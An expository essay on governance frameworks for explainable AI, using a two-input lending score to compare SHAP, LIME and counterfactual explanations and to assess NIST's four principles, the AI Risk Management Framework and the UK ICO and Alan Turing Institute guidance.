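# Governance frameworks for explainable AI: goals, strengths and limits

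## What explaining an AI decision means, and what a framework can require

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that aims to give people information about how AI systems work and why they produce particular outputs. Early logic-based programs followed rules that people had written and others could read. Most systems now in use learn from data instead, and their calculations can involve millions of numbers with no obvious meaning. Two events in 2016 brought the problem to wide attention. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set up a funding programme for explanation methods, and the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a "right to explanation".

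Since then legislators, regulators, bank supervisors and standards bodies have written texts on when an organisation must explain an AI system, to whom and how well. Neither they nor researchers have settled on a shared vocabulary. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, complain that some authors treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms while others distinguish them, and that the field has never agreed on whom its explanations are for. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, offer a definition that suits legal use. They treat an explanation as an answer to a question, spoken or implied, that helps someone understand. Applied to AI, the question is how a system works or why it gave a particular output. What counts as an explanation therefore depends on the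 question asked, and a single refused loan can prompt several questions.

### A small lending model

Suppose a lender scores applicants on two facts. R is 1 for an applicant with a regular income and 0 otherwise. P is 1 for an applicant with a clean payment record and 0 otherwise. The score is

40R + 30P + 20RP

so a regular income brings 40 points, a clean record brings 30, and having both brings a further 20. The lender approves anyone with 60 points or more. Only four kinds of applicant are possible:

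| Regular income (R) | Clean payment record (P) | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90 | approved |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | refused |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | refused |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | refused |

The applicant in this example has neither, scores 0 and is refused. If the lender bought the model from a software company, then under the EU's AI Act the company is the provider, the lender is the deployer and the applicant is the affected person.

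### Kinds of explanation

Anyone who can add can follow this model from the inputs to the score. An interpretable model is one that a trained person can follow directly, usually because its builders kept its form simple, such as a short points-based score or a few if-then rules. But even a plain weighted sum is impossible for anyone to take in once hundreds of inputs contribute to it, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* For a model too complex to follow, the alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output.

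Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models rather than on black boxes explained after the fact. The objection to these post-hoc explanations concerns faithfulness, or how correctly they reflect what the model did. (NIST, the US standards agency, calls this explanation accuracy.) Many post-hoc methods build a simpler substitute for the model. Rudin reasons that if the substitute matched the model everywhere, nobody would need the original, so the substitute must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time gives a wrong account in the other 10%. Even when the outputs agree, the substitute may reach them in a different way. For example, most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history, both of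 which correlate with race in American data. A substitute could reproduce their predictions fairly well with a rule about race that the models themselves do not contain.

Developers usually defend complex models as more accurate. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) starts from the premise that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. Rudin argues that for tabular data with meaningful columns, complex models are often only negligibly more accurate than simple ones. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict rearrest and that takes more than 130 factors. A three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicted rearrest equally well. Credit data are mostly of this tabular kind, so a lender who claims to need a complex model should at least show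 what it gains. The argument is harder to make for images, where Rudin accepts that interpretability is much more difficult to define.

A question may also concern the whole system or a single decision. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez et al., 2017) compares a description of the system to an explanation of how to bake a cake, which sets out the rules without referring to a particular cake. Someone who asks about a decision generally wants the reasons for that outcome. A supervisor deciding whether the lender may use its model would want to see the formula, which explains the system. The applicant wants to know what counted in one case, which the formula may not make plain. For example, in the lending model, a clean payment record is worth 30 points to a person without a regular income and 50 to a person with one.

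None of this would show that the lender was right to refuse. Miller (2017) writes in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that a justification gives reasons why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*. For the refused applicant, the explanation is that both inputs were 0 and the score fell short of 60. A justification would have to defend the model, with evidence that people with irregular incomes default more often, a reason for setting the threshold at 60, and a legal basis for using these facts.

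Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, thinks that borrowers need a justification more than an explanation. A bank that hands over a list of weights may comply with a duty to explain and leave the borrower no wiser, so Górski would read the European right to an explanation in credit as covering legal justification too. But a lender could justify a decision with an innocuous reason when a protected characteristic, such as sex or race, had actually tipped the score. Only a faithful explanation would reveal that, so a justification still needs an explanation to support it.

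### Dividing a refusal into reasons

Feature attribution, the most common form of post-hoc explanation for a single output, gives each input a share of that output. The best-known method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), comes from Lundberg and Lee. It adapts the economist Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution to the problem of dividing a joint cost among the people who incurred it, treating the inputs as the people and the model's output as the cost.

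The calculation compares the person with a reference case, here an applicant with R = 1 and P = 1, who scores 90. The refused applicant scores 0, so the difference to divide among the inputs is −90. The calculation changes the reference case into the refused applicant one input at a time and records how much the score changes at each step. It repeats this for every possible order, then averages the results for each input to get its share.

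| Order of changes | Effect of income | Effect of payment record |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 90 to 30: −60 | 30 to 0: −30 |
| Payment record first | 40 to 0: −40 | 90 to 40: −50 |
| Average | −50 | −40 |

Income receives −50 and the payment record −40, which add up to the −90. Shapley values always add up in this way. The 20 bonus points are lost as soon as either fact is missing, and averaging assigns half of that loss to each. Ten inputs can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, compared with two ways for two inputs, so software for real models generally estimates the average.

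If the reference case is instead an applicant with R = 1 and P = 0, who scores 40, the refused applicant differs only in income, so income receives the whole difference of −40. The payment record is 0 in both cases, so its share is 0. It no longer counts as a reason for the refusal, although the model, the applicant and the decision are the same. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes Shapley values as answers to questions of the form "why this output rather than that one?", and here the question changed from "why 0 rather than 90?" to "why 0 rather than 40?". The same paper warns against using an average output for the comparison, since there may be no possible case that has it. For example, a lender whose applicants averaged 55 points would be comparing people with a score that this model cannot give.

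A lender could defend the choice of R = 1 and P = 0, though it may look contrived. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest that a refused borrower will often be better served by a reference case that matches the borrower on everything the borrower cannot change. A lender who regards past payments as unchangeable would arrive at this comparison. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue instead that because a refusal notice explains why the lender refused rather than approved, the reference case should be someone the lender would approve, preferably someone close to the threshold. Their rule seems better for a refusal. The lender would also refuse an applicant with 40 points, so a comparison with that applicant cannot explain the refusal.

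Real credit data show the same dependence. *Do not explain without context* (2021) explained one defaulting borrower's score against all customers, against customers who had repaid and against customers who had defaulted, and the importance of the inputs changed with the comparison group. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes lenders choosing reasons by comparing an applicant with the average person who received credit or with the general population, so both comparisons are plausible.

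There is also more than one way to compute a Shapley value. The method above, which uses a single reference case, is what Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley. Lundberg and Lee's original definition of SHAP averages the model's output over many possible inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if the average is taken over training cases that resemble the person whose decision is being explained, an input the model never uses can still receive a substantial share. An instruction to "use SHAP" therefore leaves open how to compute the values, and that choice can change the explanation.

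LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of the applicant's data, runs them through the model, and fits a simple model to the results, giving most weight to the copies nearest the original. If the simple model is a weighted sum of a few inputs, its coefficients are the explanation. When the four possible applicants are weighted equally, the fit values a regular income at 50 points and a clean record at 40. If each difference from the refused applicant halves a profile's weight, the values fall to about 46.7 and 36.7. LIME describes how the score responds to changes around a person, whereas SHAP divides up the difference between the person's score and that of a reference case. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's usual weights, which its designers chose by rule of thumb, do not guarantee that the parts add up to the model's output. With equal weights, the fitted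 sum for the refused applicant is −5, while the true score is 0.

### What would have had to differ

Income is the top-ranked reason when the refused applicant is compared with the approved one. But if the refused applicant finds a steady job, the new score is 40 and the lender refuses again. Clearing up the payment record alone would give 30. Feature attribution doesn't show whether a change would be enough, because it divides up a score, and the lender's decision depends on whether the score reaches 60.

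A counterfactual explanation of a decision states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have received it on £45,000. The paper proposes such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, without disclosing the model's internal logic. Ideally, the explanation describes the smallest change that would have altered the decision. That change may involve several inputs, as when a lender would have approved an applicant with both a regular income and a clean payment record.

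Cases like this are common. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) tested a credit model and found that 41.0% of the people it turned down could reverse the result by changing one input. Another 36.8% had to change two or more, and the remaining 22.2% could not reverse it by any change open to them. A notice that points to one thing to fix would have been no use as advice to the other 59%.

Counterfactual explanations also have gaps. A complex model usually allows many of them for the same person, and someone has to choose which to give. The smallest change that would alter the decision may also be impossible to make. In Górski's example, a borrower learns that the bank would have approved the loan for someone aged 50 or younger. This is useless as advice but could be very useful as grounds for a complaint about age discrimination, which is a reason to keep such explanations even when the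 person cannot make the change.

Faithfulness does not determine which of these explanations to give. Suppose the lender writes, "We refused you because you have no regular income." With a clean payment record but no regular income, the applicant would have scored 30 and still been refused, so the sentence is true if it means that lacking a regular income was enough for a refusal. With a regular income and the same poor record, the applicant would have scored 40 and also been refused, so the sentence is misleading if it suggests that a regular income would have changed the decision. Shanklin and colleagues find this ambiguity throughout the tests that researchers use to measure faithfulness, and conclude that anyone who demands a faithful explanation must also decide what it is supposed to assert.

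Inputs that act together raise a related difficulty. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit might add 4 to a risk score, but only in combination, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each input 2, so a notice with room for two reasons names missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4. If the figure for credit use were an error in the file, the borrower would have no prompt to check it. These difficulties arise even when the arithmetic is correct, and there is also evidence that explanation methods disagree with one another and that people can manipulate them.

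### Accountability and audit

An applicant who knows exactly why a lender refused them still has no power over the lender. That power requires accountability, which the political scientist Mark Bovens defined as a relation between an actor and a forum. In his definition, as quoted in *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor "may face consequences". *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) illustrates these elements with Magna Carta, which allowed any four of 25 elected barons to bring a complaint to the king of England and all 25 to enforce redress. Kun states that without the last element, a sanction, there is no accountability.

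For the refused loan, the lender could be the party that answers for the decision, and the party that judges could be a court, regulator or ombudsman with power to order a fresh decision or impose a fine. The applicant can start the process but seldom judges its outcome. The model cannot be the party that answers, because a fine would have no effect on it. Dividing responsibility between the lender and the software company is harder. If the lender has the duty to explain but only the company knows the formula, the lender can do little more than pass on what the company chooses to disclose. A framework that makes the deployer (here, the lender) responsible therefore needs to give it some right to information from the provider (the software company).

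A forum also needs a way to test what it is told, such as an audit, which checks a system and its records against stated criteria. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes internal audits by an organisation's own team from external audits by independent firms, researchers or official bodies. Internal auditors have closer access, but outsiders rarely see their results and give them less credence. The paper also separates auditability from explainability. Good logs and documentation can make a system auditable even if nobody can explain how it works, though explanations make the auditor's task easier.

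How much an audit establishes depends on its criteria. Brandes, who studies the records that organisations keep of individual decisions, observes that software can check whether a record has the required entries, but only a reader can tell whether they are specific enough to use. Checking whether the entries are true requires evidence from outside the record, and whether the decision was correct is a further question. In one experiment, Brandes planted single defects in three invented records, producing 164 faulty versions. An automatic format check caught every version that lacked a required entry and none of the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the route of challenge were all blank. The records and defects were artificial, but the same limits apply to checks of loan notices. An auditor can easily confirm that the lender gave a reason, but needs the formula,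 the applicant's data and the reference case to confirm that −50 is the right share for income.

### Kinds of framework and their force

The texts that call for explanation differ in who writes them and in what follows if an organisation takes no notice.

| Kind | Usual author | Consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Governments, expert groups, companies | None in law; perhaps some embarrassment |
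| Guidance | Regulators | None for the guidance alone, but the regulator may find a breach of the law behind it |
| Law | Legislatures, and agencies with power to make rules | Fines, orders, lawsuits |
| Supervision | Bank supervisors | Critical findings, and orders to repair a model or stop using it |
| Technical standards | Standards bodies | None, unless a law, contract or certificate refers to the standard |
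| Audit schemes | Legislatures, professional bodies, audit firms | Anything from a lost certificate to a fine, depending on who requires the audit |

The distinction between binding rules and guidance matters in practice. In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a circular stating that lenders must give applicants accurate reasons for a decision even when a complex algorithm makes it. The bureau withdrew the circular in 2025, but as Shanklin and colleagues note, the statute and its official interpretation remained in place, so lenders still had that duty. A single text can also contain both binding and non-binding parts. The numbered articles of an EU regulation are binding, while the recitals before them only help lawyers interpret the articles.

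A voluntary standard can be more precise than a binding law. A legislature can require "clear and meaningful" explanations without specifying a method, a reference case or a test, all of which a voluntary standard can specify.

### Four questions

Asking the same four questions of each, with the refused applicant in mind, makes it easier to compare texts as different as a statement of principles and a banking rule.

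- How does the framework define explanation? The lender might have to disclose the formula, list the main reasons, state what would have changed the outcome, or defend the use of the model.
- Who answers for the explanation, and to whom? The duty may fall on the software company, the lender or both, and the recipient may be the applicant, a supervisor or a court.
- What could an auditor check? At the least, an auditor can see whether a notice exists. Checking that its reasons are faithful takes access to the model and a stated test.
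- What does the framework leave unspecified? If it is silent on the reference case, the lender can name the payment record as a reason or omit it, and defend either notice with correct arithmetic. If it prescribes one method for everyone, the lender may have to send the applicant a ranking of reasons when the useful information is that both facts must change.

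## NIST's four principles of explainable AI

In August 2020, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft set of principles for explainable AI and asked for comments. NIST lists more than 50 replies, including ones from Bank of America, the credit bureau TransUnion, Google and Cynthia Rudin. The final version, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NISTIR 8312), by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, came out in 2021.

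Phillips and colleagues accept that some AI systems need no explanation, and they address only systems whose makers intend or have a duty to make them explainable. They describe the principles as a roadmap for later work on measurement. When the draft came out, Phillips told NIST's press office, "I don't think we know yet what the right benchmarks are for explainability."

### What each principle requires

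Phillips and colleagues define an explanation as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. The output is the system's outcome or action, such as approving or denying a loan application. The process covers the procedures, design and workflow behind the system, including its documentation and information about the data used to build it. These definitions are deliberately broad. Commenting on the draft in *MITRE Response to NIST Call for Comments*, Hadjimichael (2020) asked whether "evidence", "support" and "reasoning" were synonyms. (MITRE is a non-profit company that does research for the US government.) The final text still uses all three without distinguishing them.

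The first principle, Explanation, requires a system to deliver or contain evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. It sets no standard for the quality of that evidence or those reasons, so a lender that printed "score 0, minimum 60" on every refusal letter would satisfy it.

The second principle, Meaningful, requires that the intended recipients understand the explanation. Suppose the letter reads, "We refused you because you have lived at your address for less than a year." Any applicant can understand that, but it is false because the lending model does not use addresses. The first two principles allow such a letter, as Phillips and colleagues acknowledge, because neither requires an explanation to be correct.

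The letter fails the third principle, Explanation Accuracy, which requires an explanation to correctly reflect the reason for the output, the system's process, or both. This is separate from decision accuracy, which is whether the system reached the right answer, so a lender can accurately explain a mistaken refusal. Kwan, of San José State University, objected that the draft covered outputs and neglected inputs. The final principles have the same gap. If a credit bureau has mixed up two people's files, a letter citing the payment record accurately explains the model's output, even though the record belongs to someone else.

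The fourth principle, Knowledge Limits, requires a system to operate only under the conditions its makers designed it for, and only when it is confident enough in its output. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird-identification program, which should decline to name a species if given a picture of an apple or of a bird that is too blurred. The lending model has a similar problem with an applicant newly arrived from abroad who has no payment record. P is 0 for anyone without a clean record, so the model treats the newcomer like someone who has missed payments. A letter that gave the payment record as a reason would be clear and would accurately describe how the model decided, so only the fourth principle gives the lender a reason to hold the case back.

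Hadjimichael doubted that this principle belonged in the list. The MITRE response argues that it governs how a system is used and does not describe a property of explanations. It may also be impossible to follow, since a classifier trained only on birds has no concept of "not a bird". If a system does report low probabilities for every species, the user already has the warning. The lending formula illustrates the first objection. It produces a score but no measure of confidence, so the lender would have to add a separate check for missing records.

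Hadjimichael also noticed that the draft stated the principle in a stronger and a weaker form, and the final version still does. Under the definition, the system operates only within its limits, while under the conclusion it need only express them. The weaker wording would let the lender score the newcomer and attach a caution.

### Accuracy against intelligibility

A full account of a system may be useless to most people who receive it, but a short one may leave out much of what the system did. Phillips and colleagues compare this to a neuroscience professor who explains a finding in detail to a colleague and much more simply to an undergraduate. They also cite the weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which works because it is brief, even though it does not explain why forecasters issued the warning. They therefore allow flexibility in measuring explanation accuracy.

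That flexibility is easy to defend when a short explanation leaves out only detail, but harder when it leaves out something that would change what the reader does, as when a letter mentions only the applicant's lack of a regular income. NISTIR 8312 offers no test for telling a harmless omission from a misleading one.

Counterfactual explanations also fit the third principle awkwardly, because they can be true of a decision without describing the process that produced it. Whether that is enough depends on how one reads the "and/or" in the principle, which asks an explanation to reflect the reason for the output "and/or" the system's process. The passage on Wachter and colleagues does not settle this. The draft said they argue that explanations "do need" to be accurate in this sense. Hadjimichael pointed out that the sentence was missing a "not", but the final version still omits it.

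How much detail an explanation should give depends on who is asking and why. The draft sorted explanations into five categories, mostly by who benefits. Hadjimichael could not see a clear difference between benefit to the user and benefit to the owner. In the final version, Phillips and colleagues describe explanations by purpose and style, although the abstract still mentions five categories. Purpose is the reason someone wants an explanation. For example, a developer may be looking for a fault, and a regulator may be checking compliance. Style covers the level of detail, the format, and how much the person can interact with the system.

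For a refused applicant, interaction may matter most. Phillips and colleagues call a standard letter a declarative explanation, which answers one fixed question. In a one-way interaction, the person can choose the question, such as "Would a job be enough?" In a two-way interaction, the system can also ask the person questions. They wrote in 2021 that they knew of no two-way systems, but chatbots can now interact this way.

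More interaction reveals more of the model. Phillips and colleagues warn that several explanations together can expose proprietary details that a single explanation would not. With the lending model, anyone who obtained the scores for all four kinds of applicant could work out the whole formula.

### Measuring explanations of the refused loan

NISTIR 8312 reviews several ways of measuring whether an explanation is meaningful. Researchers can ask people to rate the explanation, or compare their speed and accuracy on a task with and without it. They can also test simulation, which is whether a person can predict what the system will do. In forward simulation, the person predicts the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and its output, then predicts the output after a stated change to the input. More information does not always help people simulate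 a model. In an experiment on house prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people could sometimes simulate a less transparent model better, perhaps because the more transparent version gave them too much information.

Researchers can test an explanation's accuracy by checking how often a substitute model's outputs match those of the original. Another common test is to alter the inputs that an explanation ranks as important and record how much the output changes. With images, for example, the tester deletes the most important pixels first and measures the drop in the classification score. Phillips and colleagues review no measures for knowledge limits, because they found little work on them.

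These tests leave open which reference case to use, and that choice changes the refused applicant's explanation. Phillips and colleagues describe SHAP as comparing each input with a "default value", meaning the reference case, but give no rule for choosing it. As before, income and the payment record receive −50 and −40 when the reference case is an applicant with both advantages, and −40 and 0 when it is one with only a regular income.

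Both attributions pass the input-altering test if the tester resets each input to its value in the reference case. With the first reference case, resetting income raises the applicant's score by 40 and resetting the payment record raises it by 30. With the second, resetting income raises it by 40 and resetting the payment record has no effect. Both results agree with the rankings, but the attribution that omits the payment record does slightly better because its figures match exactly.

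Counterfactual simulation gives a different result. Suppose readers know that the applicant scored 0 and needed 60. They see one of the attributions and predict new scores by adding back the lost points.

| Change | Actual result | Predicted from −50 and −40 | Predicted from −40 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular income only | 40, refused | 50, refused | 40, refused |
| Clean record only | 30, refused | 40, refused | 0, refused |
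| Both | 90, approved | 90, approved | 40, refused |

Readers of the first attribution predict every outcome correctly, though two of the scores they predict are 10 points too high. Readers of the second wrongly predict that an applicant who fixes both problems will be refused. But a tester who asked only about finding a job would prefer the second attribution, because it leads readers to the exact score of 40. Phillips and colleagues describe this type of test but don't specify which changes to ask about or how many correct answers count as a pass. A lender could therefore present either attribution as accurate, and an auditor relying only on NISTIR 8312 would have no threshold for rejecting it.

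This limitation is understandable in a document that NIST presents as a first step. People need to know which properties of an explanation they are measuring before they can measure them, and the four principles separate properties that are easily confused. An auditor can at least use them to say that one letter is unintelligible and another is untrue. Still, the comments on the draft suggest that readers wanted more. Haga and Vickers, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, found its purpose and scope unclear. PwC questioned the assumption that AI systems can be clearly identified, which matters for a lender whose model is a two-line points score. Hadjimichael asked for guidance on how to apply the principles in each sector. For credit, that guidance could have included a rule for choosing the reference case, which general principles are unlikely to supply.

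### People as a comparison

Phillips and colleagues also report that people mostly do badly on the same four principles when they explain their own decisions. In studies of "choice blindness", participants misremember what they chose and then give reasons for selections they never made. People also misreport which facial features they use to recognise someone. Having to explain a judgement can make it less accurate. For example, people detect lies better when they can respond indirectly than when they must state whether someone is lying. Listeners do not always understand the explanations they get, either. Research on forensic scientists' evidence to juries found most types of explanation misleading or confusing.

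People do somewhat better at recognising the limits of their knowledge. They are poor at estimating their ability relative to others, but their confidence in a particular decision predicts, better than chance, whether that decision is correct.

A loan officer who refuses an applicant and cites the payment record may have invented that reason after making the decision. If machines' explanations only have to be as accurate as people's, the standard is low. Phillips and colleagues note that some people would accept this standard and others would hold machines to a much higher one, but they do not take a side. Hadjimichael thought the comparison between people and machines contributed little and suggested that NIST either justify it or cut it.

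There is a good case for the higher standard. A lender can rerun its model repeatedly with one input changed and compare the results with the explanation. It can't test a loan officer this way, because the officer will remember the first application. A fault in a model also affects everyone it scores, whereas an officer's habits affect only that officer's cases. The evidence about people is a reason to check loan officers' stated reasons more carefully, but it does little to justify false explanations from software.

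### The AI Risk Management Framework

The principles reached a wider audience through the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST released in January 2023 for voluntary use in any sector. It groups an organisation's work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST has since added a profile for generative AI.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the framework, cites NISTIR 8312 and adds a distinction between explainability and interpretability. Explainability means a representation of the mechanisms by which a system operates, and it answers "how" the system made a decision. Interpretability means what an output signifies given the system's purpose, and it answers "why". For the refused loan, the "how" is the formula, and the "why" is that the applicant scored below 60, which the lender treats as too great a risk. But NISTIR 8312 used "self-interpretable"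 for models that a person can read directly, so a developer told to make a system more interpretable might simplify the model or rewrite the refusal letters, and could find support in NIST's publications for either.

Measure 2.9 of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, its main action on explanation, calls on organisations to explain, validate and document the model and to interpret its output in context. In a companion playbook of suggestions, NIST recommends inherently explainable models, such as decision trees, where possible. This goes further than NISTIR 8312, which only reported the dispute over whether such models sacrifice accuracy. The playbook also advises organisations to check explanations for fidelity, consistency and resistance to manipulation, and to test them before deployment with users and people the decisions might affect. Knowledge limits reappear under Measure 2.6, which concerns safety.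 This fits Hadjimichael's view that knowledge limits are not a property of explanations.

An auditor could ask the lender for records of all these tests. The framework does not specify what the results should be, because NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. Under Measure 1.1, an organisation can also document that it will not or cannot measure a characteristic, so a lender that recorded that it could not measure explanation accuracy would still be following the framework.

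Neither text specifies who owes the refused applicant an explanation. Every sentence in the four principles has "a system" or "an explanation" as its subject, and none mentions the lender or the software company. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020), British guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, and The Alan Turing Institute, starts from the position that people should be able to hold someone accountable for an AI-assisted decision. NIST's playbook does suggest that organisations record who is accountable for a system, and the framework includes processes for appeals. But each organisation decides whether to adopt them, and NIST has no power under the framework to penalise one that does not, so the applicant can appeal only if the lender chooses to allow it.

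Version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework was still current in autumn 2026, with a revision in progress. According to an update notice now on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. None of those changes concerns explanation. On 29 September 2026, a further order directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" but left existing legal definitions unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name*). NIST's retitled topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still lists the framework under its old name.

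Progress on measurement has been slower than the 2021 roadmap implied. NIST's explainability page, *AI Research* (2020), announced plans for measurement methods and a "metrologist's guide" to AI systems, but the agency no longer updates the page. Its newer work leaves more to organisations. In August 2026 NIST published a draft method for building customised AI evaluations, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts with one-size-fits-all tests. A lender could use such a method to test its refusal letters, but would presumably still have to choose the reference case and the pass mark.

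## The British guidance on explaining decisions made with AI

In October 2017, almost three years before NIST published its draft, an independent review of the British AI industry by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti called for a framework for explaining AI decisions. They wanted the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), to write it with The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The government agreed in April 2018, and *Explaining decisions made with AI* came out in May 2020.

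The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute wrote the guidance in three parts for different readers. Part 1, mainly for compliance staff, sets out definitions and types of explanation. Part 2, for technical teams, describes six tasks, and Part 3, for senior managers, covers the roles, policies and records they need. The guidance applies to decisions that people make with the help of AI as well as fully automated ones. The ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* states that the guidance is not a statutory code, so a lender breaks no law merely by ignoring it, but may still breach the UK GDPR, the British version of the European regulation.

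### The citizens' juries

Before drafting began, the ICO and health researchers in Manchester commissioned two citizens' juries, in which members of the public spend several days hearing and questioning experts before they answer a policy question. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that 451 people applied. The organisers picked 18 in Manchester and 18 in Coventry, so that each group resembled the population of England in age, gender, ethnicity and education. They also tried to match the jurors' initial comfort with automated decisions to the results of a national survey. Each jury sat for five days in February 2019, and each juror received £500.

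The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. For each use, they chose between three imaginary systems described in the ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019). System A was 75% accurate and explained its decisions fully, system B was 85% accurate and explained them partly, and system C was 95% accurate and gave no explanation.

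| Use | Chose A (full explanation) | Chose B (partial) | Chose C (none) | Thought an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

In the medical cases, jurors wanted a fast and correct answer, and some thought patients could do little with reasons they could not change. One group in Coventry compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where the winner does not need to know the order the balls came out in. Jurors wanted job applicants and offenders to get explanations that would help them challenge a decision, do better next time or check for bias. The vote was least settled on recruitment, where 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose system B and the Manchester jurors split equally between the three systems.

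Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that the public may value explanations less than professionals often assume, especially in healthcare. The votes support this only if people must give up accuracy to get an explanation. The organisers chose the three accuracy figures to make the choice clear, and did not base them on the performance of real systems. Rudin's comparison of simple and complex models suggests that the gap in accuracy is often negligible for tabular data, which would include many recruitment and credit records. The jurors' reasons are probably more useful than the percentages. The jurors did not consider credit, but their reasons suggest that loan decisions belong with recruitment, because a refused borrower, like a rejected job applicant, may be able to change some of the facts and may suspect bias.

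The ICO thought the medical votes might mean that patients wanted a different kind of explanation, such as evidence that someone had tested the system, rather than no explanation at all. It proposed a list of explanation types for organisations to choose from. It also held three discussions with data scientists, executives, and lawyers and compliance staff in March 2019. Some executives said that companies blamed technical difficulty for not explaining decisions when the real obstacle was more likely cost. Some organisations had not yet decided who was responsible for their AI systems, a problem that Part 3 of the guidance is meant to address.

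### Six types of explanation

The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* describes six types of explanation, each with two forms. A process-based explanation shows that the organisation designed and ran the system responsibly. An outcome-based explanation accounts for one decision. For the refused loan, these explanations might cover the following.

| Type | Process-based | Outcome-based |
|---|---|---|
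| Rationale | How the lender chose its model and its way of extracting reasons | Why the applicant scored 0 and needed 60, in plain language |
| Responsibility | Who built the model, who runs it and who answers for it | Whom to ask for a human review, and what happens next |
| Data | Where the training data came from and how the lender checked them | Which facts about the applicant the lender used, and their sources |
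| Fairness | What the lender did to find and reduce bias | Whether similar applicants of another sex or ethnicity got the same result |
| Safety and performance | How the lender tests accuracy, reliability, security and robustness | Whether the system worked properly in this case, and how uncertain its results are |
| Impact | How the lender considered the effects on applicants and society | What the refusal means for the applicant, and what would have changed it |

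The data explanation covers errors in the inputs, which NIST's principles don't cover. An applicant who learns which payment record the lender used, and where it came from, can spot a credit bureau's mistake. The responsibility explanation is, strictly speaking, entirely about process, as the ICO concedes, but it includes the practical details of an appeal, such as how long a review will take and what the reviewer will consider.

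According to the ICO, the main purpose of an explanation is to justify the result to the person it affects. This partly meets what Górski wants for borrowers, because the lender has to defend its model as well as describe it. But a lender could still send the applicant several truthful pages about bias checks and accuracy tests without mentioning that approval required both a regular income and a clean payment record.

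Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities and colleges, thought the six types were the draft's most significant contribution. It also asked for an objective definition of AI. The final guidance still defines AI largely by listing techniques. One of these is the supersparse linear integer model, a method of learning a short points-based score from data. The guidance would therefore cover the lending model if a computer had worked out its points. If the lender's managers had chosen the points, it would be less clear whether the guidance applied.

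### From choosing explanations to delivering them

Part 2 begins with the choice of explanation types. The ICO's *Task 1* advises putting rationale and responsibility first in most cases, then adding others to suit the sector and the possible harm. For a tool that filters job applications, the ICO adds fairness, because a model trained on past appointments might favour people from all-male schools. For a tool that looks for cancer in scans, it adds safety and performance. The ICO still considers it highly likely that the patient will need the reasons for the diagnosis, although 31 of the 36 jurors preferred a stroke system that gave no reasons. The lender would probably add fairness and data. It should record why it made these choices, but the ICO's *Summary of the tasks to undertake* also allows it to replace the six types with its own list.

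The second task is to collect and prepare data with the explanation in mind. The lender would label its inputs clearly and avoid any it could not explain to an applicant. Someone who had to describe P in plain words would probably notice that it lumps newcomers with people who have missed payments. The lender could then separate the two groups before building the model.

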